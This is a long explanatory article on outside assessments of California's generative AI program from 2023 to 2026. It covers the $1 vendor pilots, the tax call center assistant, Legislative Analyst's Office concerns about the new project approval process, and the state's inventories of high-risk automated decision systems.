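# Criticism and outside assessments of California's state government generative AI program

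## What California set up and promised to disclose, 2023–2024

California's executive branch has been testing, buying and deploying generative AI since September 2023, when Governor Gavin Newsom started the program with an executive order. Generative AI (GenAI) is software trained on large datasets to produce new text, images, audio or code. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees the state's technology, procurement and personnel departments, leads the program. Outside assessments have come from the Legislative Analyst's Office (the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal and policy adviser), staff who prepare budget hearings, reporters, unions, researchers and advocacy groups. Much of this work concerns the cost and pace of the first projects and how much the public can learn about the systems in use.

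The argument about disclosure involves two separate requirements to list risky systems, which people often confuse. Newsom's order required agencies to list their high-risk uses of GenAI. Assembly Bill 302, which Newsom signed five weeks later, required the California Department of Technology (CDT) to list high-risk automated decision systems, most of which don't generate content.

### The executive order

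Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 on 6 September 2023. The order, published in full on the State of California's *Executive order* page, consists mostly of tasks with deadlines. GovOps and three partners had 60 days to draft a report on the most useful applications of GenAI in state government and their risks. Guidelines for buying and using the technology were due by January 2024. CDT had until March 2024 to build "sandboxes", isolated environments for testing tools. By July 2024, every agency under the governor had to "consider" pilot projects, and state workers were to have access to training. Guidance on vulnerable communities was also due by July 2024, and guidance on the state workforce by January 2025.

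GovOps coordinates the work, and CDT sets technology policy, runs the sandbox and receives the inventories. The Department of General Services handles procurement, the Office of Data and Innovation helps evaluate the tools, and the Department of Human Resources works on training. The State of California's procurement guidelines (2024) make each department responsible for the tools it uses. *Technology Letter 24-01* (California Department of Technology, 2024) required departments buying GenAI from July 2024 to rate each purchase as low, moderate or high risk, and to consult CDT before awarding a contract for one rated moderate or high.

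GovOps published the report on benefits and risks in November 2023, as ordered. Most of the later guidance was late. The procurement guidelines appeared in March 2024, two months late, and the State of California's *Reports* page dates the guidelines on vulnerable communities to December 2024 and the workforce guidance to July 2025. Delays of this size are ordinary in government, but the timing of the workforce guidance was awkward because the state had already signed its first contracts to put pilot tools into real use.

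Newsom also promised consultation. *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (California Governor's Office, 2023), the press release that accompanied the order, described "a formal process" for developing policy recommendations with legislators and stakeholders. The order's wording is looser, stating that the agencies "shall engage with the Legislature" and with organizations that represent state employees. It gives neither group a vote on the pilots and creates no rights enforceable in court. The administration accordingly approved the pilots without the Legislature, which became a point of dispute in 2025.

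Anica Walls, president of SEIU Local 1000, the union that represents tax department staff, told the Sacramento Bee in 2025 that notice tended to arrive when it was "a little too late" to matter. Government Technology's *In California, an AI Assistant Is Helping Collect Taxes* reprinted the story. GovOps spokesman Roy Kennedy replied that labor partners had met the agency's teams more than a dozen times. Both accounts could be true. Walls did not deny that meetings took place and gave no specific example of exclusion, but she objected that management treated an invitation as involvement.

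### Five pilots at a dollar each

For its first pilots, the state used a procurement method called Request for Innovative Ideas (RFI2), which dates from a 2019 Newsom order. Under RFI2, a department describes a problem instead of specifying what it wants to buy, as it would in an ordinary purchase, and vendors compete to propose solutions and then test them. The administration issued five of these requests in January 2024. On 9 May, the California Government Operations Agency's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024) named the vendors that would run a proof of concept, a small test of whether a tool can do the job.

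| Pilot | Department | Intended use | Test vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax call center | Tax and Fee Administration | Search reference materials and draft answers for agents | Ignyte Group, SymSoft Solutions |
| Vulnerable road users | Transportation (Caltrans) | Find places where pedestrians and cyclists face high crash risk | Deloitte, INRIX |
| Traffic mobility | Transportation (Caltrans) | Analyze traffic patterns and bottlenecks | Accenture, Deloitte |
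| Language access | Health and Human Services Agency | Translate health and benefits documents | Accenture |
| Facility inspections | Public Health | Document inspectors' findings and match them to state and federal rules | Accenture, Ignyte Group |

GovOps announced that the state would pay each vendor $1. The tax department's contract with one vendor, *RFI2 #29440 Proof of Concept SymSoft Solutions, LLC* (California Department of Tax and Fee Administration, 2024), caps payment at $1.00. Five companies filled nine places, so vendor fees for the whole round were either $5 or $9, depending on whether the dollar applied to each company or to each test. The separate cap in the SymSoft contract suggests that it applied to each test.

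Nick Maduros, the tax department's director, said in an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2024) that the state would be "out a dollar" if the tests showed no benefit to the public. That figure excludes the staff, data and access to a CDT cloud environment that the state supplied under the SymSoft contract, and the contract lists no price for any of them. Officials told the Associated Press that they had no estimate of what the tools would eventually cost. They did not release the agreements that day, but GovOps later posted them.

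### The tax call center, from problem to contract

The tax department collects sales taxes and dozens of other taxes and fees. In 2022–23 its call center answered over 660,000 calls and 127,000 chat messages, according to the State of California's *Call center productivity project* page. Agents had to search scattered guides and manuals while the caller waited, or ask a more experienced colleague. The problem statement was that slow research led to long waits, abandoned calls and a greater chance of wrong answers.

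Vendors submitted short concept papers on 5 February 2024, and the department chose two of them, Ignyte and SymSoft, to test their ideas. SymSoft's contract ran from the end of April 2024 to January 2025 and allowed up to six months of testing in the sandbox. The company had to build its assistant inside CDT's cloud, block sensitive data from entering it, and let up to 50 employees try it for 15 business days. To pass, the tool had to reach "document result accuracy of at least 95 percent" and produce answers faster than agents could without it. SymSoft wrote the test plan, ran the technical tests and drafted the final report. The department alone decided whether to accept the results. Passing only made the company a candidate for the next phase, in which vendors could submit proposals for full implementation.

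The trade publication Tax Notes obtained a December 2024 report on the test. *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI* (Hollingsworth, 2025) reports that the accuracy of SymSoft's answers fell by 6 percent in the first phase of testing and rose by 4 percent in the second. These figures are changes in accuracy, so they do not show whether the tool ever met the 95 percent threshold. Agents who tried the tool worried that newer colleagues would not recognize a wrong or incomplete answer. Almost all of the agents who tried it thought it should be at least as accurate as a person.

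The department went ahead, and in April 2025 the governor's office announced a contract with SymSoft, whose assistant runs on Anthropic's language model Claude. Bloomberg Tax's *California Tax Department Keeps GenAI Use at Call Center* (2025) reported a price of up to $444,600 for one year. Agents began using the assistant with taxpayers on 22 August 2025. The software transcribes the call, removes personal information, identifies the question, searches the department's materials and drafts a reply, which the agent may use or ignore. An initial analysis found that it saved 1.5 percent of agents' time on calls. The department estimated that, at the center's call volume, this would allow over 10,000 more calls a year.

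Victoria Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Hollingsworth that this was an "extremely high-risk use case", because taxpayers who follow bad advice can incur penalties. The department excuses taxpayers who relied on mistaken written advice, but not those who relied on what an agent told them by phone. This difference predates the assistant, whose answers the department delivers only by voice. Alfred Buck, the department's taxpayers' rights advocate, expects the tool to reduce errors overall. An inventory should show whether the state itself rated the assistant as high risk.

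### Two inventories

GenAI produces new content, such as a paragraph answering a tax question. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) defines an automated decision system as one that issues "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" that assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. Such a system can use machine learning or plain statistics. It counts as high-risk when the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, for instance on someone's housing, job, credit, health care or treatment in criminal justice.

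The categories can overlap, since a GenAI tool that recommended which applicants should receive a benefit could belong on both lists. The tax assistant drafts answers for an agent to check, so it seems to count as GenAI but, on an ordinary reading, not as a high-risk automated decision system.

When the state issued its GenAI procurement guidelines in March 2024, the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters pointed out that they would not have covered the fraud-detection algorithm at the state's unemployment office. Its article *If California government wants to use AI, it will have to follow* cited a Legislative Analyst's Office finding that the office denied more than 600,000 claims after it adopted that algorithm and a new identity check. Amy Tong, then the GovOps secretary, replied that this did not make the guidelines weak. That is fair, since the order was about GenAI, but a fraud score is much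 closer to what AB 302 describes. A reader who took the GenAI rules for the state's rules on AI in general would have missed the systems with the worst record. In practice, how much AB 302 would cover came to depend on how agencies read its definition.

| | GenAI inventory | AB 302 high-risk inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive Order N-12-23 | State statute |
| Subject | High-risk uses of GenAI | High-risk automated decision systems, generative or not |
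| Who is covered | Agencies and departments under the governor | State departments, California State University, the parole board and professional licensing boards |
| First deadline | 60 days after the order (early November 2023) | 1 September 2024 |
| Required contents | None specified | Decisions supported, benefits, alternatives, research on efficacy, data used, safeguards |
| Recipient | CDT | Two legislative committees, in yearly reports from CDT due from January 2025 until 2029 |
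| Public copy | None found | Yes |

The California Department of Technology (CDT) has posted its AB 302 reports, including *High Risk Automated Decision Systems ADS Report 2025* (2026). The GenAI inventory has been less visible. The order did not define "high-risk", as Morgan Lewis' *Governor Newsom Issues Executive Order on Use, Procurement and Development* (2023) noted, and offered only the example of consequential decisions about access to essential goods and services. In March 2024, four months after agencies' lists were due, the state widened the task to all uses of GenAI and told agencies that directions would follow "at a later date". Since January 2025, CDT has compiled the inventory itself from its GenAI intake records, according to the State of California's *Reporting* page.

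A month later, the California Department of Technology (CDT)'s *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025) described the high-risk GenAI inventory as intended "for annual reporting to the State legislature". But the policy it announced, in the California State Administrative Manual's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction*, has agencies submit their lists to CDT only "upon request" and does not mention the Legislature.

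No public copy of the GenAI inventory can be found. It is missing from the state's page of GenAI reports and from the list of deliverables in the California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order*. In the California State Assembly's *Agenda* (2025) for a March hearing, Assembly budget staff listed five reports published under the order, and the inventory was not among them. Web searches don't turn up a copy either, although one could conceivably be in the state's open-data portal. CDT may well hold a complete list.

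The order required agencies to send the inventory to CDT but did not require anyone to publish it, so the state technically broke no promise. However, GovOps had called transparency "a foundation for ongoing GenAI work" in the State of California's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023). Without the inventory, outsiders cannot tell how the state rated the tax assistant or any other GenAI tool.

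### Senate Bill 896

A mid-2024 version of Senate Bill 896, by Senator Bill Dodd, would have written into law the duty to inventory high-risk GenAI uses and submit the results to CDT on request, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 896 (Dodd)* (2024). The version Newsom signed on 29 September 2024, the California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), omits that clause.

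The surviving requirements are narrower. CDT must update the report on benefits and risks as the technology changes. The Office of Emergency Services must analyze, as appropriate, the threats GenAI poses to critical infrastructure and give the Legislature a high-level summary every year.

Under the most concrete addition, a state agency that uses GenAI to communicate directly with someone about government services or benefits must disclose that GenAI produced the message and explain how to reach a human employee. The disclaimer must appear at the start of a letter or email, throughout an online chat or video, and at both the beginning and end of an audio message.

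The law's requirements are less clear when a human relays the information, as at the tax call center, where an agent reads the AI draft and decides what to tell the caller. The statute refers to using GenAI "to directly communicate with a person", which does not obviously describe that arrangement. The State Administrative Manual is broader and calls for a disclaimer on any content for government services that GenAI "created or substantially altered". Under that wording, a taxpayer who hears an AI-drafted answer from a human agent may also be entitled to a notice.

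## The Legislature's analysts question the cost and pace of the pilots, 2024–2025

The Assembly budget subcommittee that reviews GovOps and CDT considered the pilots on 16 April 2024, about three weeks before GovOps named the test vendors. Its staff wrote in the agenda that the administration had provided periodic updates, but that there had been "a lack of substantive engagement" with the Legislature about the long-term plan. Legislative staff write these agendas to give members background and suggested questions, and their comments are not votes of the Legislature. This item was for information only.

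Staff asked what data the vendors would see, how the tax department would keep employees from relying too heavily on its assistant, whether the Public Health tool would recommend citations or penalties against health facilities, and what the pilots would cost after the tests. The agenda included only a partial answer on cost: any later contract would depend on "outcomes, budget appropriations, and resource availability".

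CDT told staff that the participating departments would pay "minimal" cloud charges in addition to the $1 vendor fees. Its award entry to NASCIO (2024), the national association of state technology chiefs, gave a cap of $500,000 for each sandbox, or $2.5 million in total if each of the five pilots had one sandbox. Actual charges may have been far lower, but the state does not appear to have published a total.

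The Little Hoover Commission, an independent body that examines how California's government works, was friendlier when it heard testimony on AI that year. Government Technology's *California Working on ‘Responsible Adoption’ of Generative AI* described the commissioners' input as "mostly complimentary", with some concern about failed implementations and risks to critical infrastructure. GovOps secretary Amy Tong told them that the state was "trying to not follow the rush" and that staff were monitoring the pilots inside sandboxes. The commission did not have to approve funding, which may partly explain its friendlier tone.

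The Legislature set its own conditions in the Budget Act of 2024 (Assembly Bill 107), which covered the fiscal year from July 2024 to June 2025. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*Budget Act of 2024*, 2024), required GovOps to meet every month with legislative staff and report on every task in the executive order and on the results and funding source of any proof of concept. Lawmakers also anticipated that a department might need more money to buy a tool after testing it, so they required GovOps to help it submit a request through the annual budget process.

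The act also barred GovOps from running department pilots that would knowingly include sensitive personal information, personal information on minors, student records or medical information protected by federal law. Departments could use de-identified data for research to justify a request to expand a pilot.

Brian Metzker, the LAO analyst who follows the program, told the subcommittee in May 2025 that all the GenAI provisions applied only to 2024–25 and that the Legislature would have to include them in the next budget to keep them. It is unclear whether it did. If not, the ban on medical data lapsed at the start of the fiscal year in which Public Health wanted to start using its inspection tool, and inspections of health facilities can involve patient records.

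### March 2025: approval without the Legislature

In the California State Assembly's agenda for the subcommittee's hearing on 18 March 2025, staff complained that the administration had approved the tests without the Legislature, as the executive order allowed. Lawmakers usually influence technology projects by deciding whether to fund them, but when the state pays a vendor a dollar for a test, they have almost nothing to decide. Staff expected to learn more in the May Revision, the governor's updated budget proposal. Each project would then either come to the Legislature as a funding request or proceed because the Department of Finance judged that the department running it could pay for it from its existing budget. In the latter case, the Legislature might never vote on the project separately.

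Staff were also waiting for CDT's first list of high-risk automated systems, required under AB 302, and the workforce report that the executive order called for. The administration said the workforce report was under final review, and said so again in May. The California Government Operations Agency's *Supporting a GenAI-ready State Workforce* (2025) came out in July, with strategies for preparing existing employees and criteria for departments to evaluate their GenAI efforts. It built on a July 2024 workforce report, so departments already had some guidance.

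The staff also asked whether personal information from future GenAI projects could reach federal immigration authorities, or states that offer bounties related to reproductive and transgender care. The question reflected the change of administration in Washington.

The agenda also described a second round of pilots. The housing department wanted to track housing plans and programs across the state, the Employment Development Department wanted better recession forecasts, and the Department of Finance wanted help summarizing information for its bill analyses. Staff asked whether the new round would cost the state a significant amount. These pilots would use a new approval process, the Project Delivery Lifecycle (PDL), which became the main subject of the LAO's criticism.

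### The LAO and the new approval process

The LAO published its analysis in April 2025. CapRadio's *Newsom announces new AI agreements for government work* (2025), published on 29 April, places it just before the governor's announcement of three contracts that day. Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5's later *Assembly Budget Agenda* (2025) dates the analysis to April 2024. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the recommendations it reprints concern the 2025–26 budget and the PDL, which CDT did not release until February 2025. There is no sign of a separate LAO report on the pilots from 2024.

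CapRadio reported that the LAO had called the projects' timeline "aggressive and premature". Metzker described the analysis more narrowly at the 21 May hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 on State Administration* (2025). He testified that it dealt largely with how quickly the administration was introducing the new approval process while the first tests were still unresolved. The LAO did not recommend stopping any of the pilots.

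In slides for state departments in March 2025, the California Department of Technology (2025) compared the PDL with the older Project Approval Lifecycle.

| | Older process | PDL |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Business analysis, comparison of alternatives, solicitation analysis, project readiness, then construction | Preparation, proof of concept, minimum viable product, then expansion in phases |
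| Approval | The department's parent agency approves the opening stage; CDT approves the next three, two of them jointly with Finance | The parent agency approves the opening stage; CDT and Finance jointly approve the next three |
| Documents | About 100 | About 25, depending on complexity |
| LAO | Receives notice of CDT approvals | Receives notice of CDT approvals |

The PDL keeps the same number of approval points but gives Finance a say at one more. It cuts the paperwork by about three-quarters and moves testing to the start. Under the older process, a department plans the whole project and compares alternatives before building anything. A department using the PDL first tries a tool, then builds a minimum viable product (the first working version put to real use, with only the essential functions), and then decides in phases how far to expand it.

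As a result, the scope and cost of a project become clear only gradually. The California Department of Technology (CDT) warns departments in its *Project Delivery Lifecycle Workbook* (2025) that a novel GenAI solution "requires resources (known and unknown) to build and maintain it". CDT's October 2025 form, the *Project Delivery Lifecycle Executive Transmittal*, lets a single approval cover both preparation and the proof of concept, but later phases need further CDT approvals.

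This was why the LAO was concerned about cost. Metzker told CapRadio that the state did not have "the full scope and cost of the entire project", which the Legislature typically expects before it agrees to spend "millions or tens of millions of dollars annually". Tens of millions a year was well above any price made public for these pilots by then, but lawmakers could not rule it out under the phased process.

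The subcommittee's May agenda reprints the LAO's three recommendations:

- The Legislature should use the 2025–26 budget to require a report, by the end of 2025, on the outcomes and lessons of the first round of tests. At the hearing Metzker said the report should cover at least what the state learned from each test, whether a contract followed, and its amount and terms.
- The administration should use the PDL only for the first two rounds of pilots until the end of June 2026. Lawmakers could also require a report on how the process had worked and consider whether it needed changes to allow effective oversight.
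- The monthly meetings should continue through 2025–26 and cover workforce training as well as the pilots.

These are modest requests. None would have canceled a contract or required a full cost estimate before a test.

Jarrett Johnson, CDT's chief deputy director, defended the PDL at the May hearing. He said CDT wanted to avoid the years that IT projects can take to plan and carry out, and that sandboxes let departments evaluate a tool long before making a significant investment. He said oversight would remain very similar. CDT would include the LAO on approval letters, list the projects on its public dashboard and prepare planning documents retroactively for the first round.

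The slides largely support Johnson on approvals. CDT's PDL templates also include financial analysis worksheets, so departments still have to estimate costs. But a copy of an approval letter shows the LAO that CDT has made a decision, not necessarily what the test found. The retroactive paperwork also suggests the LAO had a point about the order of events, since CDT designed a process around lessons from the first round before it finished documenting that round.

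### The April contracts

*Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), released on 29 April, announced the SymSoft contract for the tax call center and one contract for each of the two Caltrans pilots. Newsom spoke at the Los Angeles headquarters of Accenture, which won the traffic mobility contract. Accenture would use OpenAI's technology, supplied through Microsoft, and would also try to detect incidents faster. Deloitte won the road safety contract with Google's Gemini, and Caltrans would evaluate its findings before acting on them.

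The governor argued that California's buying process had been too slow and that its newer method let the state test tools quickly and safely. According to the announcement, the tax department temporarily moves 280 additional employees to its call center in peak filing periods, and it hoped the assistant would reduce the need for this. Trista Gonzalez, the department's director, said the project would show whether call centers across state government could use the technology.

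The announcement listed no price for any of the three contracts. Gonzalez's remark also shows why the LAO kept asking about scope. The state was already treating a one-year contract for one call center as a trial for a much larger purchase.

### The $8 million request

The May Revision, released two weeks later, asked for up to $8 million for the Department of Public Health to build a minimum viable product from the facility inspection pilot. That is about 18 times the maximum reported price of the tax department's one-year contract.

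Subcommittee staff wrote that the Legislature "was originally told" the projects would have "no impacts to the state's general fund", the main account for general tax revenue. They contrasted this assurance with the May Revision, which contained several proposals to fund parts of the GenAI rollout. They named only one of the proposals, the $8 million for Public Health.

All of that money was to come from the Internal Departmental Quality Improvement Account, not the General Fund, according to the California Department of Public Health's *May Revision Highlights* (2025). The department's *2025-26 May Revision Estimate* (2025) places the account within the state's Special Deposit Fund. The account's income includes penalties on clinics, hospitals and other facilities that fail to protect patients' medical information, according to a bill digest published by CalMatters. The subcommittee's agenda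 also names the account, just before the complaint about the General Fund.

At the hearing Sharon Quirk-Silva, the subcommittee's chair, added $7.5 million from a special fund and about $350,000 from another fund to the $8 million, for a total of nearly $16 million. Officials from Finance and GovOps objected that the added items were not GenAI proposals. Justyn Howard, a deputy secretary at GovOps, said one of them was a technical correction to let the Office of Data and Innovation pay for its normal work, which the January budget had left out by mistake, and nobody at the hearing contradicted him.

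Taken literally, the complaint does not hold for the only example it names. Whether anyone promised that the projects would never need new money is also hard to verify. The staff did not say who made the promise, and their own April 2024 agenda had made later contracts depend on budget appropriations.

The staff's broader point, that a pilot advertised at a dollar now needed state money, was stronger. Penalty revenue is still public money, and the department could have used it to improve its work in other ways. The request also came with little explanation. Senate Budget Subcommittee No. 3's *Subcommittee No. 3 Agenda* (2025), for a hearing the day before, records that the Senate had not yet received the detailed proposal from Finance. Most of Public Health's other May requests carried the same note, so the cause was probably a general delay in paperwork rather than an attempt to hide the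 GenAI project.

Quirk-Silva asked why the Legislature was only now seeing the request. Howard replied that Public Health had no estimate when the governor proposed his budget in January, because it still had to evaluate the tests and negotiate with the vendor it chose. He said the department now had a better estimate and could not absorb the cost. In answer to another member, Carl DeMaio, Howard said three projects already had signed contracts and the departments were paying for them from existing resources.

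That answer means that only one of the first five pilots had led to a request for additional money by May 2025, which weakens the claim that costs were spreading through the budget. It still leaves a concern about oversight, because the three signed contracts went ahead without a funding request to the Legislature, and a department's existing budget can include General Fund money. Staff had asked in the agenda what employees, computers and networks the pilots were using, but no one gave figures at the hearing.

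Quirk-Silva also said that the administration was not giving the Legislature enough oversight. Howard pointed to the monthly meetings and said the administration had pressed for legislative staff to take part to ensure transparency. He did not object to continuing them. But Metzker testified that the LAO had not seen the expanded Public Health contract and did not know how the tests had informed the decision to proceed. The LAO had evidently not learned this from a year of monthly meetings, although the budget act required GovOps to report test results to legislative staff.

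### Testing first or pricing first

The administration had a good argument for testing tools before estimating their full cost. In January 2024, nobody could have said with much confidence what a tool for writing up health inspections would cost or whether it would work, and the planning needed for a full estimate could have cost more than the test. If the tool had failed, the state would have lost some staff time and cloud charges instead of the money spent on a large contract.

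The argument weakens once a department asks for millions of dollars. By May 2025 Public Health had tested the technology and chosen to go ahead, so it should have been able to explain what it had learned. A cheap test is meant to give decision-makers evidence before they spend heavily, but the Legislature had to consider this request without that evidence. The $8 million may not have been the full cost either, because the request covered one year and the first working version, with no estimate for later expansion or maintenance.

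An early test can also make a project harder to reject. By the time lawmakers see a price, the department has trained staff, prepared data and begun negotiating with a vendor that has already built a prototype. The LAO's proposed outcomes report would have addressed much of this problem at little cost, since the state would have had to write down the results of tests it had already run. On the evidence of the hearing, the administration was right to test before estimating the full cost, and the LAO was right that lawmakers needed the results before paying for the next stage.

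On 28 May, a week after the hearing and without waiting for the 2025–26 budget, the California Department of Technology (2025) announced the first agreement of the second round, between the Department of Finance and a company called Authorium. Finance was now testing a tool under the PDL, a process in which it is also one of the two bodies that approve projects.

It is unclear whether the final 2025–26 budget included the $8 million or adopted any of the LAO's recommendations. *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2025), Senate Budget Subcommittee No. 4's list of items for a vote on 10 June, has no GenAI item under GovOps or CDT. The subcommittee therefore probably didn't vote on the matter separately, but negotiators could have added budget language later, and the Public Health request belonged to a different subcommittee. The Assembly subcommittee returned to the pilots in April 2026.

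The PDL spread beyond GenAI. Slides for vendors from the California Department of Technology (2025) had raised the possibility of using it for other technology projects in 2026. By July 2026, the department's *Project Delivery Lifecycle (PDL)* page stated that the process "applies to all types of projects". The LAO's proposed limit would have expired at the end of June, so the wider use does not in itself contradict the LAO's advice, but the limit was meant to give the Legislature time to evaluate the process first.

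## The high-risk inventory goes from zero systems to six, 2025–2026

CDT dated its first list of high-risk automated systems January 2025, but Assembly budget staff were still waiting for it that March. The list was empty. In June 2026 CDT published a second list, with six systems in use. Agencies had been running some of them for years, so much of the change came from how agencies answered the survey rather than from new technology.

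### What the law counts as high-risk

AB 302 covers systems whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgment. It excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, identity and access tools, calculators and databases, according to Public.Law's copy of *Government Code section 11546.45.5*.

The law names six areas of impact for high-risk systems: housing or accommodations, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. These are examples, introduced by the word "including", so a decision in another area can also qualify if its effect is legal or similarly significant.

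The law doesn't cover the University of California, the Legislature, the courts, local governments, school districts or most boards whose members the governor or the Legislature appoints. Exempt courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research memos, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI*, a reprint of a June 2026 CalMatters story.

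### The empty list

The first inventory was the California Department of Technology (CDT)'s *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). CDT had surveyed 204 agencies by the end of August 2024, and none of the 198 that responded reported a high-risk system. The six that did not respond included the Secretary of State and two California State University campuses. CDT sent weekly reminders and planned to press those six for answers, but it described no follow-up with the agencies that reported having no high-risk systems. In the same document, CDT gave fraud detection as an example of what automated decision systems do well.

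Reporter Khari Johnson challenged the result on 28 May 2025 in CalMatters' *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government*. The main examples came from two departments that had told CDT they used no high-risk systems. The Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation assessed most prisoners with COMPAS, a scoring tool that others had reported to be racially biased. The Employment Development Department had used the Thomson Reuters fraud-detection algorithm that CalMatters raised in 2024 before pausing benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 holidays. A state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

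COMPAS is the firmer example because the corrections department had used it for at least a decade by 2026, and criminal justice is one of the six named areas. EDD's answer is harder to judge because the department refused to tell Johnson whether it still used the algorithm, arguing that such details could help criminals. A year later, it listed a Thomson Reuters fraud tool as in use and described it in general terms, which suggests it could have confirmed at least that much in 2025.

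Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that the California Department of Technology (CDT) did not know which algorithms agencies were using and relied on them to report accurately. Asked whether the prison and unemployment systems qualified, Porat said it was up to agencies to interpret the law. In a page of answers for agencies, *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Data Collection*, CDT likewise refers anyone who needs help with the statute to their own legal counsel. But CDT also gives worked examples there, and it writes that agencies should report one of them, a system that recommends approving or denying benefits. The page is undated, so agencies may not have had the examples in 2024.

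Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, an advocacy group, said agencies should expand their definition if it left out an algorithm like EDD's. The statute's wording already covers such an algorithm, because losing unemployment benefits is a significant effect and the list of six areas is not exhaustive.

Johnson also compared the inventory of zero systems with the estimated cost of a 2024 bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which would have required agencies to assess the risks of algorithms that make consequential decisions. Three analyses by legislative appropriations staff put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with ongoing costs in the billions. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with an inventory of zero. Porat could not fully explain the difference and suggested that agencies might have had future systems in mind. But AB 302 also covers proposed systems, so this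 would account only for systems that agencies had not yet proposed.

CDT refused to give CalMatters the separate GenAI inventory that Newsom had ordered. Its chief information security officer, Vitaliy Panych, said sharing it would be an unnecessary security risk.

### The June 2026 inventory

CDT released the second inventory on 12 June 2026, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*. The yearly report to the Legislature was due by 1 January, so the public saw it more than five months after the deadline. CDT may have sent it to legislators earlier, since the law sets no publication date.

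The California Department of Technology (CDT) surveyed 182 agencies for its *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*. That was down from 204, mainly because CDT now counted California State University once instead of campus by campus. CDT received 175 responses and excused the other seven agencies, four because another body had answered for them. Four agencies reported a total of eight systems.

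| System | Agency | Status | What it does | GenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | In use | Scores a prisoner's needs from an interview and other data, and suggests rehabilitation programs | No |
| California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) | Corrections | In use | Predicts from age, gender and criminal record whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release to parole | No |
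| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | In use | Recommends how severely to respond to a parole violation, and whether to keep or discharge a parolee | No |
| Proctorio | CSU | In use | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | No |
| Turnitin AI writing detection | CSU | In use | Estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a student's work | No |
| Thomson Reuters Fraud Detect | EDD | In use | Sorts unemployment claims into high, medium and low fraud risk | No |
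| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Cannabis Control | In development | Checks whether packaging may break the rules against appealing to children | Yes |
| Customized GPT | CSU | Discontinued | Identified job applicants who met minimum qualifications | Yes |

The agencies' descriptions indicate that none of the six systems in use is generative. Turnitin's tool looks for AI-generated text, but its output is an estimate. The two GenAI entries are the cannabis tool, which uses an OpenAI model, and a hiring test that one CSU campus was developing in spring 2025 and CSU dropped in October.

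CalMatters pointed out that the inventory omits the tax call center assistant, the state's new Poppy assistant and CSU's contract for a version of ChatGPT. Those omissions are mostly defensible under AB 302, because an assistant that drafts text does not by itself score or classify anyone. But a general language model can become a high-risk system through how it is used, as it did in the hiring test when the campus set one up to sort applicants. CDT gave a weaker reason for leaving out tax tools, writing that the six named areas do not include "tax-related" systems. It listed EDD's fraud tool and the cannabis analyzer even though they also fall outside those areas, at least as the agencies labeled them.

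The corrections entries give the most detail about consequences. A person with a CSRA score of 5, the highest, cannot join the state's community reentry programs and faces "High Control" supervision on parole. The department cannot change an automated score. Anyone who thinks their score is wrong must appeal to the county that reported the criminal history. The score also affects recommendations on parole violations and discharge, so an error in an old record could affect several decisions. Parole agents can override those recommendations if they give reasons.

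The inventory includes much less information about accuracy. The statute calls for the results of any research on how well each system works. CSU acknowledged that outside studies of AI-writing detection had found false positives, especially for non-native English speakers. EDD described its fraud checks and wrote that it monitors false positives and that staff review all the tool's output, but it cited no study and gave no figure. None of the eight entries includes an error rate, which is probably the number that people claiming unemployment would most want to see after the benefit pauses of 2020.

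### How CDT checked the answers

CDT described a fuller procedure than in the first round:

1. Each agency's chief information officer, or someone in an equivalent post, decided whether any of its systems met the definition and answered the survey.
2. CDT took the surveys that reported a high-risk system and checked that they were complete.
3. It drew up follow-up questions from four criteria. These were whether the agency had enabled the automated features, whether they had a legal or similarly significant effect on people, which area of life they affected, and whether the output was a simple one for immediate decisions or a more complex one that fed into a wider review.
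4. CDT met with the agencies to go through their answers.
5. If an agency confirmed that its system was high-risk, CDT added it to the inventory. If the agency concluded otherwise, CDT explained how to amend the survey.

CDT's substantive checks covered only systems that agencies had already flagged. An agency that answered no would have received reminders to submit the survey, but CDT described no step for verifying its answer. If the corrections department had repeated its 2024 answer, this procedure would not have detected the error.

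According to the CalMatters story, CDT attributed the longer list to more thorough evaluation, including its meetings with agencies. That explains the removals better than the additions, since interviews about flagged systems can confirm or remove them. The eight entries must have come from agencies' own reports, either in the original survey or in a supplementary one that CDT allowed after the deadline. Clearer instructions may have helped, and publicity may have too, since COMPAS and the unemployment fraud software were the two examples CalMatters had published. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

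An agency that wanted to leave a system out of the inventory could also find an argument in the fourth criterion. Under the statute, a system only has to assist a decision, and a score that forms part of a longer review does that. EDD describes its fraud tool as one of many factors, and corrections staff may not rely on a COMPAS score alone. A strict reading of the criterion could have excluded both systems, but CDT evidently did not read it that way.

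### What stayed on the list and what came off

The cannabis analyzer stayed on the list, but the Department of Finance's bill analysis tool came off it. Both use large language models. According to the California Department of Technology's *California will use GenAI to accelerate legislative bill analysis* (2025), Finance's tool helps staff summarize bills, collect cost information from affected agencies and draft analyses.

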